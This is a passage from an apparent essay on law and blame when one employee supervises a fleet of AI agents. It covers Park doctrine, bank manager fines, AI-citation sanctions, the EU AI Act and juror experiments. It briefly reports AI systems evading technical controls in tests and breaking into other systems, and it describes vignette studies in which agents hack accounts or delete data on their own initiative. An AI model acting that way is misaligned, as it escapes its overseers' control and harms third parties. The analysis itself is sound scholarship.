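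The law does not require a defendant to do what is "objectively impossible", so she can argue that she was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. If she produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she did have the power. An appeal court applied the same approach in a later food case, according to the ruling on the FDA's website. It upheld the convictions of a man named Starr, whose trial judge had considered his relationship to the violation as well as his position.

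The fines in Park were tiny, but the same law allows prison sentences. In 2016 a federal appeal court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after eggs from their farms made people ill with salmonella. They had pleaded guilty, and the government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated.

This doctrine covers food, drugs and a few other areas of public safety, such as water pollution, so it would not apply to merged customer accounts. It could apply if the wholesale company stored food and its agents controlled the cold rooms. If the supervisor couldn't change the temperature limits or stop an agent, she would have a strong argument that she was powerless, even if the company's form called her the "accountable owner". The manager who decides what the agents can do would have a much weaker argument.

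A supervisor with too many agents to oversee is probably not powerless if she can pause the whole fleet, because she could, at least in theory, prevent a violation by running fewer agents. The opinion in Park describes a duty to set up measures that keep violations from happening, and a prosecutor could argue that limiting the fleet is such a measure. The supervisor's defence would be much stronger if she had asked for a smaller fleet and her employer had refused.

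Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, argues that the law can handle many of the mistakes agents make, but that harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control. One of his examples is OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its systems had evaded technical controls during cybersecurity tests and broken into other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. A supervisor whose agents did this would be close to powerless in the sense of Park, at least the first time. The claim of powerlessness would be much weaker after a warning like the letter Park received about Philadelphia.

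### Fines on senior managers at UK banks

The regulator can personally fine senior managers at British banks for failing to control a risk that other people created. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. The regulator has to prove that a manager failed to take those steps. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken them, but dropped that plan.

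The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, helps show what counts as reasonable steps. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. SABIS, a company in the same group as TSB, had built the platform and was running it with help from its own suppliers.

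About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter saying it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and the suppliers had attached caveats to their own confirmations. The regulator described the letter as partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation" rather than statements of fact. Abarca told the bank in a single paragraph that it could rely on the letter, but he did not attach it, and the board never received it. He did not check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' confirmations critically, or make sure TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with earlier, smaller launches.

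The regulator set Abarca's fine at £116,600 and cut it by 30 per cent to £81,620 because he settled. The joint penalty TSB paid to two regulators was about 600 times as large, at £48.65 million according to the Bank of England. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that the bank also paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

Abarca was not a moral crumple zone, or at least not a clear one. He was in charge of the migration programme and of TSB's relationship with SABIS, and he could have asked for better evidence. He had also played a key part in postponing an earlier launch date, which the regulator acknowledged, along with his view that nothing should go ahead until everything was ready. The regulator didn't need to show that Abarca knew the platform would fail.

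An ordinary employee who supervises agents at a bank is not a senior manager, so she does not have this duty. She would normally be under a more general duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. The executive above her is more exposed. Abarca's case suggests that if a builder writes that its agents are ready, the executive should ask which tests the builder has finished, and ask again after any early trouble. Reasonable steps would probably mean setting limits, testing the agents and making sure that the supervisor has enough time, since nobody would expect the executive to review a large fleet's actions personally. But no UK regulator seems to have fined a senior manager over AI agents yet, so this is a prediction.

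### Lawyers who sign AI work

Courts punish lawyers for failing to check what they sign, even when somebody else wrote it. Under Rule 11 of the US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. A lawyer can break this rule without knowing that anything is wrong.

In Mata v. Avianca (2023), the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research. He could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. The judge imposed a single $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm, partly because they had stood by the invented cases after the other side questioned them. In Wadsworth v. Walmart (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a filing were invented. The lawyer who had used the AI tool had to pay $3,000 and lost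 his permission to appear in the case. Two colleagues who had signed the filing without reading it had to pay $1,000 each.

Judges have since become harsher. In Johnson v. Dunn (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not stopping the problem, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One of them, the head of the practice group, had not used the AI tool, but his name was on the filings and he had left the checking to others. The judge did not punish the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and, in her view, had acted reasonably. A fleet supervisor could easily be punished in a similar way while an employer with a good written policy is not.

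This comparison has limits, because a lawyer can refuse to sign a brief and can look up every citation in it in an hour or two, while a supervisor often has no comparable check. Still, a lawyer who has twenty agents drafting twenty briefs should expect no leniency for the volume, since each signature is a separate promise to the court.

In Ayinde v Haringey (2025), the English High Court said that in future cases of this kind it would also ask whether the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms had taken practical steps to prevent them.

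### Dismissal

Dismissal requires the least proof of all these routes. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not an illegal one, such as race. The employer does not have to show what the person knew or could control, so the wholesale employee could lose her job the day the customer complains.

A British employer needs a fair reason to dismiss an employee. For misconduct, the usual test comes from British Home Stores v Burchell (1978). The employer must genuinely believe that the employee committed the misconduct and have reasonable grounds for this after a reasonable investigation, but doesn't have to be right. At present an employee generally needs two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, but from 1 January 2027 six months will be enough.

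Fleet size could make a difference in a British employment tribunal. If a dismissed supervisor shows that she had no time to review most of the agents' actions, and her employer never looked into this, the tribunal may well find the employer's investigation unreasonable. The outcome is less clear if she had accepted the workload for a year without complaint. In much of the US, the same evidence would help her only if her employer chose to consider it or her contract required a good reason for dismissal.

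A customer's lawsuit gives the employer a reason to avoid blaming the supervisor in writing. The company is liable for her carelessness, so if its dismissal letter says she carelessly approved the deletion, the customer's lawyer will want a copy. In this respect, the company and the supervisor have the same interests in the lawsuit.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act describes an AI overseer's job in some detail, but it places the duties on organisations, not on her. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The European Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk. The rules would normally cover a fleet that ranks job applicants but not the wholesale company's invoice agents.

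None of these duties apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. The duties for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules start on 2 August 2028. A hiring system put on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after the duties start, but systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

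The European Commission's *Article 14* requires builders to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop. These requirements are close to the four conditions Passi and Singh set out for effective oversight. Article 14 doesn't limit how many systems one person can oversee, so a builder could perhaps meet every requirement for one agent and still sell it to a company that puts twenty under one named supervisor.

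As the deployer, that company has duties of its own. Article 26(2), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An overloaded supervisor could reasonably argue that "support" includes enough time, but no court has decided whether it does.

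If the company breaks these rules, a regulator can fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). An employee who oversees the system for the company is not a deployer, so she does not face this fine. A freelancer might, because an individual who uses a system professionally under her own authority can count as a deployer.

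The appointment could still become evidence against the employee. To show that it followed Article 26(2), her employer may have her sign a statement that she has the competence, training and authority to oversee the fleet. After a failure, the employer could use that statement in a dismissal hearing or a negligence case to argue that she had everything she needed. If the statement was false, for example because only the IT department could change permissions, Article 26(2) would help her because the company would have broken its own duty, though both arguments are predictions.

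Warnings could have a similar effect. Article 14 requires builders to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act gives this duty only to the builder, although the deployer controls some of the causes, such as workload and training. They think Article 26(2) plausibly requires the deployer to deal with these. They also see a considerable risk that builders will treat giving notice as enough. A notice on the screen would let the employer say the supervisor had been warned, but it wouldn't give her more time to check.

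Automation bias would also be hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one bad decision is rarely enough to establish it, since psychologists usually need many observations. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. A fleet produces thousands of time stamps, so a pattern of very short reviews would be easy to find. The same records could also help the supervisor by showing that nobody could have kept up with the agents.

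In some work, people disagree about what a correct decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose builder treats it as a sign of unfairness if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of another's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the limit, but selecting one more woman would bring it above. An overseer could give a reasonable explanation for approving this list or for stopping it, so it would be difficult to call either decision negligent.

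EU data protection law may give her another argument. It restricts decisions about people based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even when someone at the lender formally makes the final choice. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions. If a court found that a fleet's decisions were automated in this sense, the employer would struggle to claim that she had really made them.

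## How other people judge the person in charge

In several experiments, people who heard about an AI failure blamed the AI more than the person in charge, especially when the AI had chosen the harmful step itself. But nobody can sue or fire an AI, and when mock jurors had to leave it out, they often shifted part of its share of the blame to the person who had been using it.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which people read a short invented story and rate everyone in it. Such experiments can show which details change a judgement, but they are a poor guide to how a real jury or an angry customer would treat a particular supervisor.

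### When the person and the machine both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments about cars that a person and a computer share control of. In each scenario, one of them drives while the other watches and can take over, and the car kills a pedestrian. On a 100-point scale, participants rated how blameworthy the person and the computer each were and, in the first three experiments, how much each had caused the death.

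When only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed the one that made it. When both were at fault, because the driver headed for the pedestrian and the watcher failed to step in, participants blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points in the first experiment, which had 786 American online volunteers.

Participants also blamed the driving computer less when a human was in the car watching it, which is close to a measurement of a moral crumple zone. They gave it 68 points of blame when a second computer watched and failed to step in, and 57 when a person watched and failed in the same way.

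The effect may be small, though. In the fourth experiment, the stories looked like newspaper articles, and the gap among 375 participants was about 11 points. When Awad and colleagues repeated it with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap shrank to 2.6 points. This is a reason to be cautious about the other experiments described here, most of which relied on online volunteers. The jury in the Benavides case divided the fault far less evenly, two to one against the driver, but he had been reaching for his phone.

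The watcher in these stories had one car to watch and a clear chance to swerve. People may not see any mistake by a supervisor who never opened the bad merge because it was one of 600 actions that day.

### When the AI chose the harmful step

An agent has many more ways to reach its goal than a car does, and people seem to take this into account. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American volunteers stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. About 50 to 80 people read each version. The table shows the average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

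| What happens in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides by itself to get money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| As in the second row, but with the AI described as two parts | 28 | 70 for the planner, 79 for the tool |

The second row is the closest to the wholesale company's case, where nobody told the agent to delete a customer's records. Readers blamed the AI much more than the person, which is evidence against the idea of the moral crumple zone.

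Participants still blamed humans more than AI for the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack, the person received a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision.

Mentioning the AI's developer also helped the user. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger, and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Readers saw the developer and the AI as about equal causes of the loss, and they rated the user lower than readers did when no developer was mentioned. Early news reports about an accident seldom include much about what the builder did, which may be one reason the first coverage of Three Mile Island and the Uber crash focused on the operators.

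The last row of the table comes closest to testing the effect of the number of agents. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. They suggest that people spread responsibility over the parts and leave less for the user. But both parts belonged to one system, so this was not a test of a fleet. The two versions were also read by volunteers in separate experiments, whose average ages differed by almost eight years. And the user in these stories only typed a request, whereas a named supervisor's job is to watch the AI.

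Managers may also shift blame to an AI when their company calls it an "employee". *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (SUCCESS, 2026) describes a study led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which managers reviewed identical work attributed to either an AI "employee" or an AI tool. In *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) report that among more than 1,200 managers, the "employee" label lowered individual accountability for errors by 9 percentage points and raised the AI's by 8. Rogelberg (2026) argues in Fortune's *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that the AI takes the blame, the opposite of Elish's conclusion.

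This would leave a supervisor worse off overall, because managers who saw the "employee" label also found 18 per cent fewer errors. If the same happened to the wholesale employee, her catch rate would fall from 70 to about 57 per cent. Kropp and colleagues work for the consulting firm BCG, which has a commercial interest in advising companies about AI, but the result doesn't obviously serve that interest.

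### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Courts can hold only people and organisations liable, so when money is at stake, one of them has to take the AI's share of the blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested who takes it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two invented cases each. In one, a restaurant owner gave an AI agent the password to a server he shared with a neighbour and asked it to fix his slow website. The server was full, and the agent deleted the neighbour's business data without checking with anyone.

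The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. About 36 per cent of them gave the AI a share in at least one case. One juror assigned 65 per cent of the fault to the agent that deleted the data and saw no reason to blame its maker separately.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors whose first answers were identical gave very different second answers.

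| | Victim | AI company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first of these jurors passed the AI's whole share to the company. The second scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. The third blamed the company less and the user more than before, even though the facts of the case hadn't changed.

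In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, jurors moved at least part of its share to the user or the victim. Many of these jurors had only scaled up the shares, as the second juror in the table did. After allowing for that, jurors still gave the user or the victim extra blame in 26 answers, and gave some of it to the user in 16 of those.

Jurors might judge a named supervisor less harshly than these users, who acted for themselves and had no employer to share the blame. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. The jurors in this experiment all had a university degree and decided alone, so a real jury might behave differently.

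### Ignoring an AI that was right

A supervisor may also have to decide whether to believe an AI that warns her about the other agents. Experiments with mock jurors in radiology cases suggest that jurors are hard on people who dismiss a correct warning. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The researchers varied what an AI had found on the same scan.

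According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 56 per cent of participants sided against a radiologist who missed a bleed when no AI was mentioned. When the AI had missed it too, the figure was 50 per cent, which was not significantly different, so agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little or no protection. The figure rose to 73 per cent when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed.

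Jurors became more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Brown University reports that the share siding against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI fell from half to a third when jurors were told that only 1 per cent of the scans it calls clear contain a bleed.

The same kind of figure could matter a great deal to the wholesale employee. In the earlier example, her filter flags 80 actions a day and an average of 4.5 of them are wrong, so about 94 per cent of its warnings are false alarms. She has to dismiss nearly all of them to do her job. A juror who hears only that she ignored a warning will probably judge her more harshly than one who also knows the false alarm rate.

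The order in which a person and an AI look at a case can also affect how others judge the person. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up in which the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after. Penn State reports that nearly 75 per cent of the 282 participants who judged these cases found a breach of the duty of care after a single reading, compared with 53 per cent after two.

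The second reading made the radiologist look more careful but didn't help the patient. An employer could therefore copy the procedure to make its records look better without catching more errors. A second reading also takes time that a supervisor of twenty agents rarely has.

These jurors judged a doctor with one patient and one scan, and their attitudes may change. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, one of the researchers, said in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that perceptions of AI and human liability are changing quickly.

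### How responsible overseers feel

People in charge of an AI also judge themselves, and having a choice can make them feel responsible even when no choice would have helped. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions each time, and a simulated support system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

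Nobody could have prevented the final crash, but participants with only one available action felt less responsible for it than those with two, four or six. The groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly. "Approve" and "reject" buttons might similarly make a supervisor feel more responsible, even one who has no time to find out which is right. That would be worrying if Elish is correct that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

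The number of actions made no difference to how responsible participants thought the system's developer was. Its effect on their view of the AI's responsibility is less clear. In their summary, Faas and colleagues report no change, but in their results they report a significant difference. These are all the overseers' own judgements, so we can't assume that a colleague or juror would agree. The participants were also mostly inexperienced and oversaw a single drone with nothing at stake.

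### Explaining what the AI decided

Customers often want an explanation from the person in front of them, who may not have one. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. The five finance workers had to tell customers whether software had approved their loans, usually without knowing why. One worker described two friends in very similar situations; the system approved one and refused the other. He could only tell them that he didn't know why and that he was sorry.

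Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". Bank staff also described customers who had gone bankrupt because of a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The staff thought the system had missed important facts, but they had few ways to add them or change the decision.

In the management group, the AI's recommendation was the default, and a recruiting director said that picking something else "feels like the decision that needs defending." A supervisor in that position can expect questions for overruling the AI even before anything has gone wrong. The six doctors didn't have this problem because they made the final decisions themselves and their profession expected them to overrule the AI when necessary.

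Lee and colleagues did few interviews and found each kind of arrangement mainly in one kind of work, so they can't separate the effect of the AI's role from that of the profession. Because they spoke only to workers, they also can't tell us how much the customers blamed those workers.

In *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) observed similar work over several years at a German bank, a biotechnology company and a consumer goods firm. They held 139 interviews and informal conversations with loan consultants, seed sorters, recruiters and the people these experts served. The experts could not easily overrule the AI but still had to present its decisions. They kept their authority if they learned what their clients needed and adapted their explanations. Otherwise, their clients were left with decisions they could neither understand nor accept.

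The same researchers argue in *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) that companies often overlook what this does to employees. According to the blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the researchers found that where employees could not keep learning from clients, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer. A fleet supervisor may be in that position, because she might speak to a customer only after something has gone wrong. But Mayer and colleagues studied whether clients accepted decisions, not whom they blame for a disaster.

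Colleagues may also misjudge a supervisor because some corrective work goes unseen. Medsker and Virmani's AIhub essay *The accountability vacuum* (2026) describes such work by people such as data annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short contracts.

This argument isn't based on measurements, but the earlier example with three agents shows how large the effect could be. The wholesale employee catches 70 per cent of their errors, so 0.3 per cent of their actions cause trouble instead of 1 per cent. Anyone who looks only at the results will think the agents are more than three times as reliable as they are, and may wonder why the company needs her.

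### What a named supervisor should expect

None of these studies varied the number of agents that one person supervises, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. If one person supervised twenty agents, jurors might spread the blame over the agents and sympathise with her because she couldn't check them all, or they might think she should never have agreed to supervise so many. Their judgment could depend a lot on whether they know who chose the number.

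If the wholesale employee's colleagues hear that an agent deleted the records on its own initiative, many of them will probably blame the agent first. They may be less forgiving of her if they learn that she had dismissed a warning, even if nearly all such warnings are false. The company's incident form is likely to be a bigger problem for her than her colleagues' opinions, because it has a field for the responsible person and her manager can't enter the agent there.

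## Rules that tie responsibility to control

A lawmaker or company has at least five ways to decide who should answer for a fleet of AI agents. It can name one accountable person, match each person's responsibility to their control, demand proof that the oversight works, protect the supervisor by statute, or make a company pay for the harm. Several of these rules can apply at once. For the wholesale employee with twenty agents, the fairest combination is probably for her to explain what happened and take the blame only for what she could have prevented, while her employer or the builder pays for the harm.

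### Name one accountable person

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats AI agents as autonomous decision makers. SmarterArticles reports that 72 per cent of the 29 experts who replied agreed, 17 per cent disagreed and 10 per cent were neutral. Elizabeth Renieris and her three co-authors, who wrote up the results, recommended that companies "name a human accountable for every decision", because courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible.

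The experts did not vote on that recommendation, and agreeing with the statement doesn't commit anyone to it. Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a fiction that allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, pointed to the people who build agents, the companies that deploy them and whoever profits. Neither asked companies to designate a responsible employee.

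Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that governance doesn't necessarily fail when people treat agents as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management would not treat agents that way for high-stakes decisions, but thought it might be fine for others.

The history of non-human legal entities is a better argument for naming a person than the vote is. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a law article about such entities, which include corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. For two thousand years they have acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. But these officeholders usually have the powers of their office. A company director can sign contracts and dismiss staff, while the wholesale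 employee can't even change a delete permission.

Taken literally, "every decision" would make her accountable for 600 consequential actions a day, though she can review only 100. One objection is that this rule creates the position Elish warned about. A company can answer it by naming someone with more power, such as the manager who decides how many agents run and what they can do. UK banking regulation works this way.

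Renieris and her co-authors also recommended governing "the system, not the agent", so that responsibility extends to the developers, the deployer and the people who decided what the agents were for. SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two recommendations, since naming one person is much easier than arranging shared responsibility, and a court or newspaper will look for the name first. That prediction seems right. The recommendations are compatible only if the named person's duty is to explain and the other parties have duties too.

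### Match responsibility to ability and authority

Under the second rule, nobody carries more responsibility than they have power to meet. Part of the theory comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which governments and campaigners called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018:

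- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons for and against an action, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Baum and colleagues say a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. Suppose two customers with similar names are sister companies that pay separately, which is a good reason not to merge their accounts. If the agents would merge the accounts anyway, they don't track that reason.

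Baum and colleagues also distinguish the immediate reasons for an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can brake and give way perfectly without following its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the wholesale company's agents could carry out each merge without a technical fault and still act against the company's wish to keep its customers. A new human colleague would pick up that wish from training and conversation, but someone has to write it down for an agent.

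Tracing can fail even if tracking works. The employee knows she is answerable but doesn't know how the agents identify duplicates. The builder's engineers know how, but they have never seen this customer database. If nobody has both kinds of knowledge, the remedy is to change the system or train someone, since naming the nearest person as responsible doesn't give her the knowledge she lacks.

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned this philosophy into four properties that designers can aim for. One is that a person's responsibility should be commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. This is close to a principle that Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study how people share control with automated cars and aircraft, set out in 2012. They argued that ability, authority, control and responsibility should be consistent with one another. In its simplest form,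 the principle is:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should answer only for what they have authority over, and should have authority only over what they are able to handle. The employee can fairly answer for the 100 actions she reviews, because she has the authority and time to judge them, and for ignoring an alert she had time to act on. She should not answer for the delete permission, which she has no authority over, or for the other 500 actions, which she has no time to review. If the company doubles the fleet to forty agents, it has to give her more help or hold her responsible for a smaller share of the agents' actions.

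Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the early study of control systems, leads to a similar conclusion. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) draws on this law, under which a controller needs at least as much complexity and speed as the thing it controls. By this standard, someone with an "approve" and a "reject" button falls far short of what is needed to control twenty agents. But a company can close this gap by making the agents simpler, for example by limiting what they can do.

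Some companies divide responsibility sensibly without using this theory. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* describes a large American homebuilder whose agents took over administrative work from its sales staff. The staff stayed responsible for contract negotiations and complex customer requests, which they still handled themselves.

The rule is hard to apply because control is hard to measure. After a failure, the employee will say that she was powerless, and the company will say that she could have paused the whole fleet at any time. But the rule is still useful without an exact measurement, because in many cases the mismatch between responsibility and control is as large as hers.

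Identifying the step at which oversight failed also helps assign responsibility. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the wholesale company, the manager may never have written down that sister companies stay separate, or the IT department may have put the rule into a form the agents couldn't use. The agents may also have broken a clear rule, which would be for the builder to explain. The employee is the obvious person to ask only if the error appeared in records that she had time to inspect.

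### Demand proof that the oversight works

Under either of the first two rules, the argument about control may not happen until after the harm. In 2022, the legal and technology scholar Ben Green proposed settling it beforehand. He had examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He thought the policies could also do harm, because promising human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and vendor shift responsibility to frontline staff.

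Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to review and approve the agency's case before it could use the algorithm. This would shift the burden of proof from an employee who has to defend herself after a failure to the institution that wants to rely on her.

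Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price add in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that an institution should first decide what the person is there to do. They list nine roles, among them correcting errors, slowing a process down, protecting the dignity of the people affected and taking the liability. Each role has different requirements for success. Correcting errors takes time, information and authority, but a person can take the liability without any of these. A company that can't say which role its supervisor has may well have appointed her to take the liability without admitting it.

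Crootof, Kaminski and Price also warn against assuming that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both. Adding a person creates a new system, which can fail in new ways, as when the pilots of flight 447 suddenly had to take over from the autopilot. They therefore want regulators to treat the person as one part of a system that needs design and testing. Their models for this include the regulation of railways, nuclear plants and medical devices.

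Hardoon (2026) makes a related objection in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, that nearly every framework requires AI agents to be observable, controllable and auditable but assumes the human overseer is reliable. He wants overseers to meet the same standards as agents. That could easily lead to more surveillance of the supervisor, with a manager timing her approvals. It would be more useful to audit her workload, her information and her powers.

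The wholesale company, rather than the employee, would have to supply the proof. It would have to test her with planted errors and publish the result internally before it made her responsible for anything. On the earlier figures, she would stop about 12 per cent of the fleet's errors. A sensible manager would not accept that as proof of oversight, so the company would have to shrink the fleet, add a filter or remove some permissions.

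Following this rule takes money and time, and Green designed it for governments. Public approval makes sense for a welfare office because people can't choose a different one, but it would be impractical for a wholesaler to hold a public consultation about its invoices. Builders also update their models often, and each update could make the evidence out of date. It would be reasonable to require stronger proof from fleets that could do more harm. A week-long test with planted errors is enough for a fleet that handles customer records, while an outside examiner should assess one that controls medicines. Fleets whose actions are easy to undo may need no proof.

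The company could also cheat by planting errors that are easy to find. If the results matter to an outsider, such as an insurer or a large customer, that outsider should choose the errors.

### Protect the supervisor by statute

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to keep one kind of supervisor from becoming a moral crumple zone. It covers the "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control a self-driving vehicle but isn't controlling it because its self-driving feature is on. This person will not be criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself, for example if it speeds or drives dangerously.

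The immunity depends on a strict definition of self-driving. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so that they can intervene immediately. Uber's test car would have failed this requirement because its safety depended on Rafaela Vasquez watching the road. Tesla's Autopilot would have failed it too. A maker therefore can't sell a car as self-driving and also rely on the person in the driving seat to catch its mistakes.

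The user-in-charge keeps some duties. If the vehicle signals for a human to take over and the user doesn't do so within a set period, the immunity ends. The user must also be fit to drive, and remains responsible for things like insurance, the vehicle's condition and children's seat belts. A person can handle all of these duties without watching the road.

A takeover request made a fifth of a second before a crash could make the user responsible without giving them time to act. To prevent this, the Act requires an authorised vehicle to give the user enough time to prepare and take control, keep driving safely in the meantime, and be able to deal with a user who doesn't respond. An aircraft autopilot, by contrast, can meet its certification requirements by giving the pilot one second to respond on approach.

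The company that gets the authorisation answers for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the authorities, or giving them false information, can be a crime. Although the user is protected, an injured person can still claim compensation from the vehicle's insurer under a separate 2018 law, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the maker.

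The Act requires a licensed operator for a journey with nobody in charge inside the vehicle. This arrangement is the closest match to a fleet of AI agents, because an operator's staff may look after many vehicles from a control room. The licence belongs to the organisation, which has to show that it can run the service safely.

No court has tested any of this. As of early December 2026, the immunity does not appear to be in force, and the government planned to bring in the full system in the second half of 2027.

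A similar statute for AI agents would excuse the wholesale employee for the merge she never saw, unless she had ignored a clear request for help. Unlike a statute for a single car, it would also have to limit how many requests reach one person at the same time. Each of her twenty agents could give her ten minutes to respond, which would be fair for one request, but all twenty could ask at once.

A more basic objection is that the immunity makes sense because a regulator has first found that the vehicle is safe without a human watching, and no regulator certifies that an agent can safely clean up a customer database. If lawmakers gave supervisors immunity without such approval, they would remove one safeguard without replacing it. For now, an employer can give supervisors some of this protection by promising not to discipline them for errors that never reached them.

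### Make a company pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose bad deletions cost the wholesale company and its customers £40,000 a year. The figures in the table are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

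| Who would act | What they would do | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| The company, through its supervisors | Hire five more people like the employee, so that somebody reviews all 600 actions a day | £150,000 |
| The company, through its IT department | Keep deleted records for 30 days | £5,000 |
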